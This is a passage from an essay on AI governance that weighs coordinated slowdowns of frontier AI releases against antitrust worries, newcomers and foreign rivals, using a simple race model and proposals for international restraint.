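The American government has been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has called the request for exemptions "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

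It is reasonable to be suspicious when a leading company proposes a slowdown, because an agreement to slow down tends to keep the leader ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

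The hardest problem is new companies. If the incumbents wait and a newcomer doesn't, the newcomer gets the head start and the danger remains. So the incumbents have a good safety reason to want the limit to cover everyone. But such a limit also prevents newcomers from overtaking them, which is what their critics fear.

An agreement would be less likely to be abused if a public authority set the limit and its expiry date, newcomers could qualify by passing the same tests, and the companies kept their prices and plans for customers out of the discussions. Applying the limit only above a high level of capability would also exempt most small developers. The leaders would still have some advantage, because the companies already at the limit would have the most time to prepare for the next one.

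### Rivals abroad

A national rule can't bind a developer that builds and sells its system elsewhere. Suppose one of the two firms in the earlier race is abroad, and only the domestic firm has to wait. The domestic firm's profit falls from 0.237 to 0.156, while its rival's rises to 0.317. The chance that at least one of them releases an unsafe system falls only from 67 to 55 per cent.

A rule protects the domestic firm better if it covers every system sold in the country, as the EU's power to restrict market access does, because a foreign company then can't win customers there by releasing first. Both firms could still race in other countries, and a disaster that began in one of them might spread. Control over sales also does little about model weights that anyone can download or systems that companies use only internally.

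Fear of falling behind can discourage governments from making rules. Choi and colleagues observe that the American AI Action Plan prioritizes removing "red tape and burdensome regulation" and that the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the AI Act until 2027. Governments can be in their own fear-of-missing-out race, in which each would regulate if it expected the others to.

A country whose companies are ahead can delay releases for longer without falling behind. If foreign systems are six months behind, its companies could observe a four-month waiting period and stay in first place, although they would use up most of their lead. Amodei uses this reasoning when he argues that coordination among companies in democratic countries could gain time without giving up the American lead. The argument is weaker if foreign developers can copy published discoveries or catch up faster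 than expected.

A longer delay would require an international agreement. Choi and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might cooperate as the United States and the Soviet Union did to manage the risks of nuclear weapons. Each side would need to detect a secret project in time to respond, which becomes harder as both accumulate computing power during the pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions proposals to enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could lead to an attack on a country that had kept its promise.
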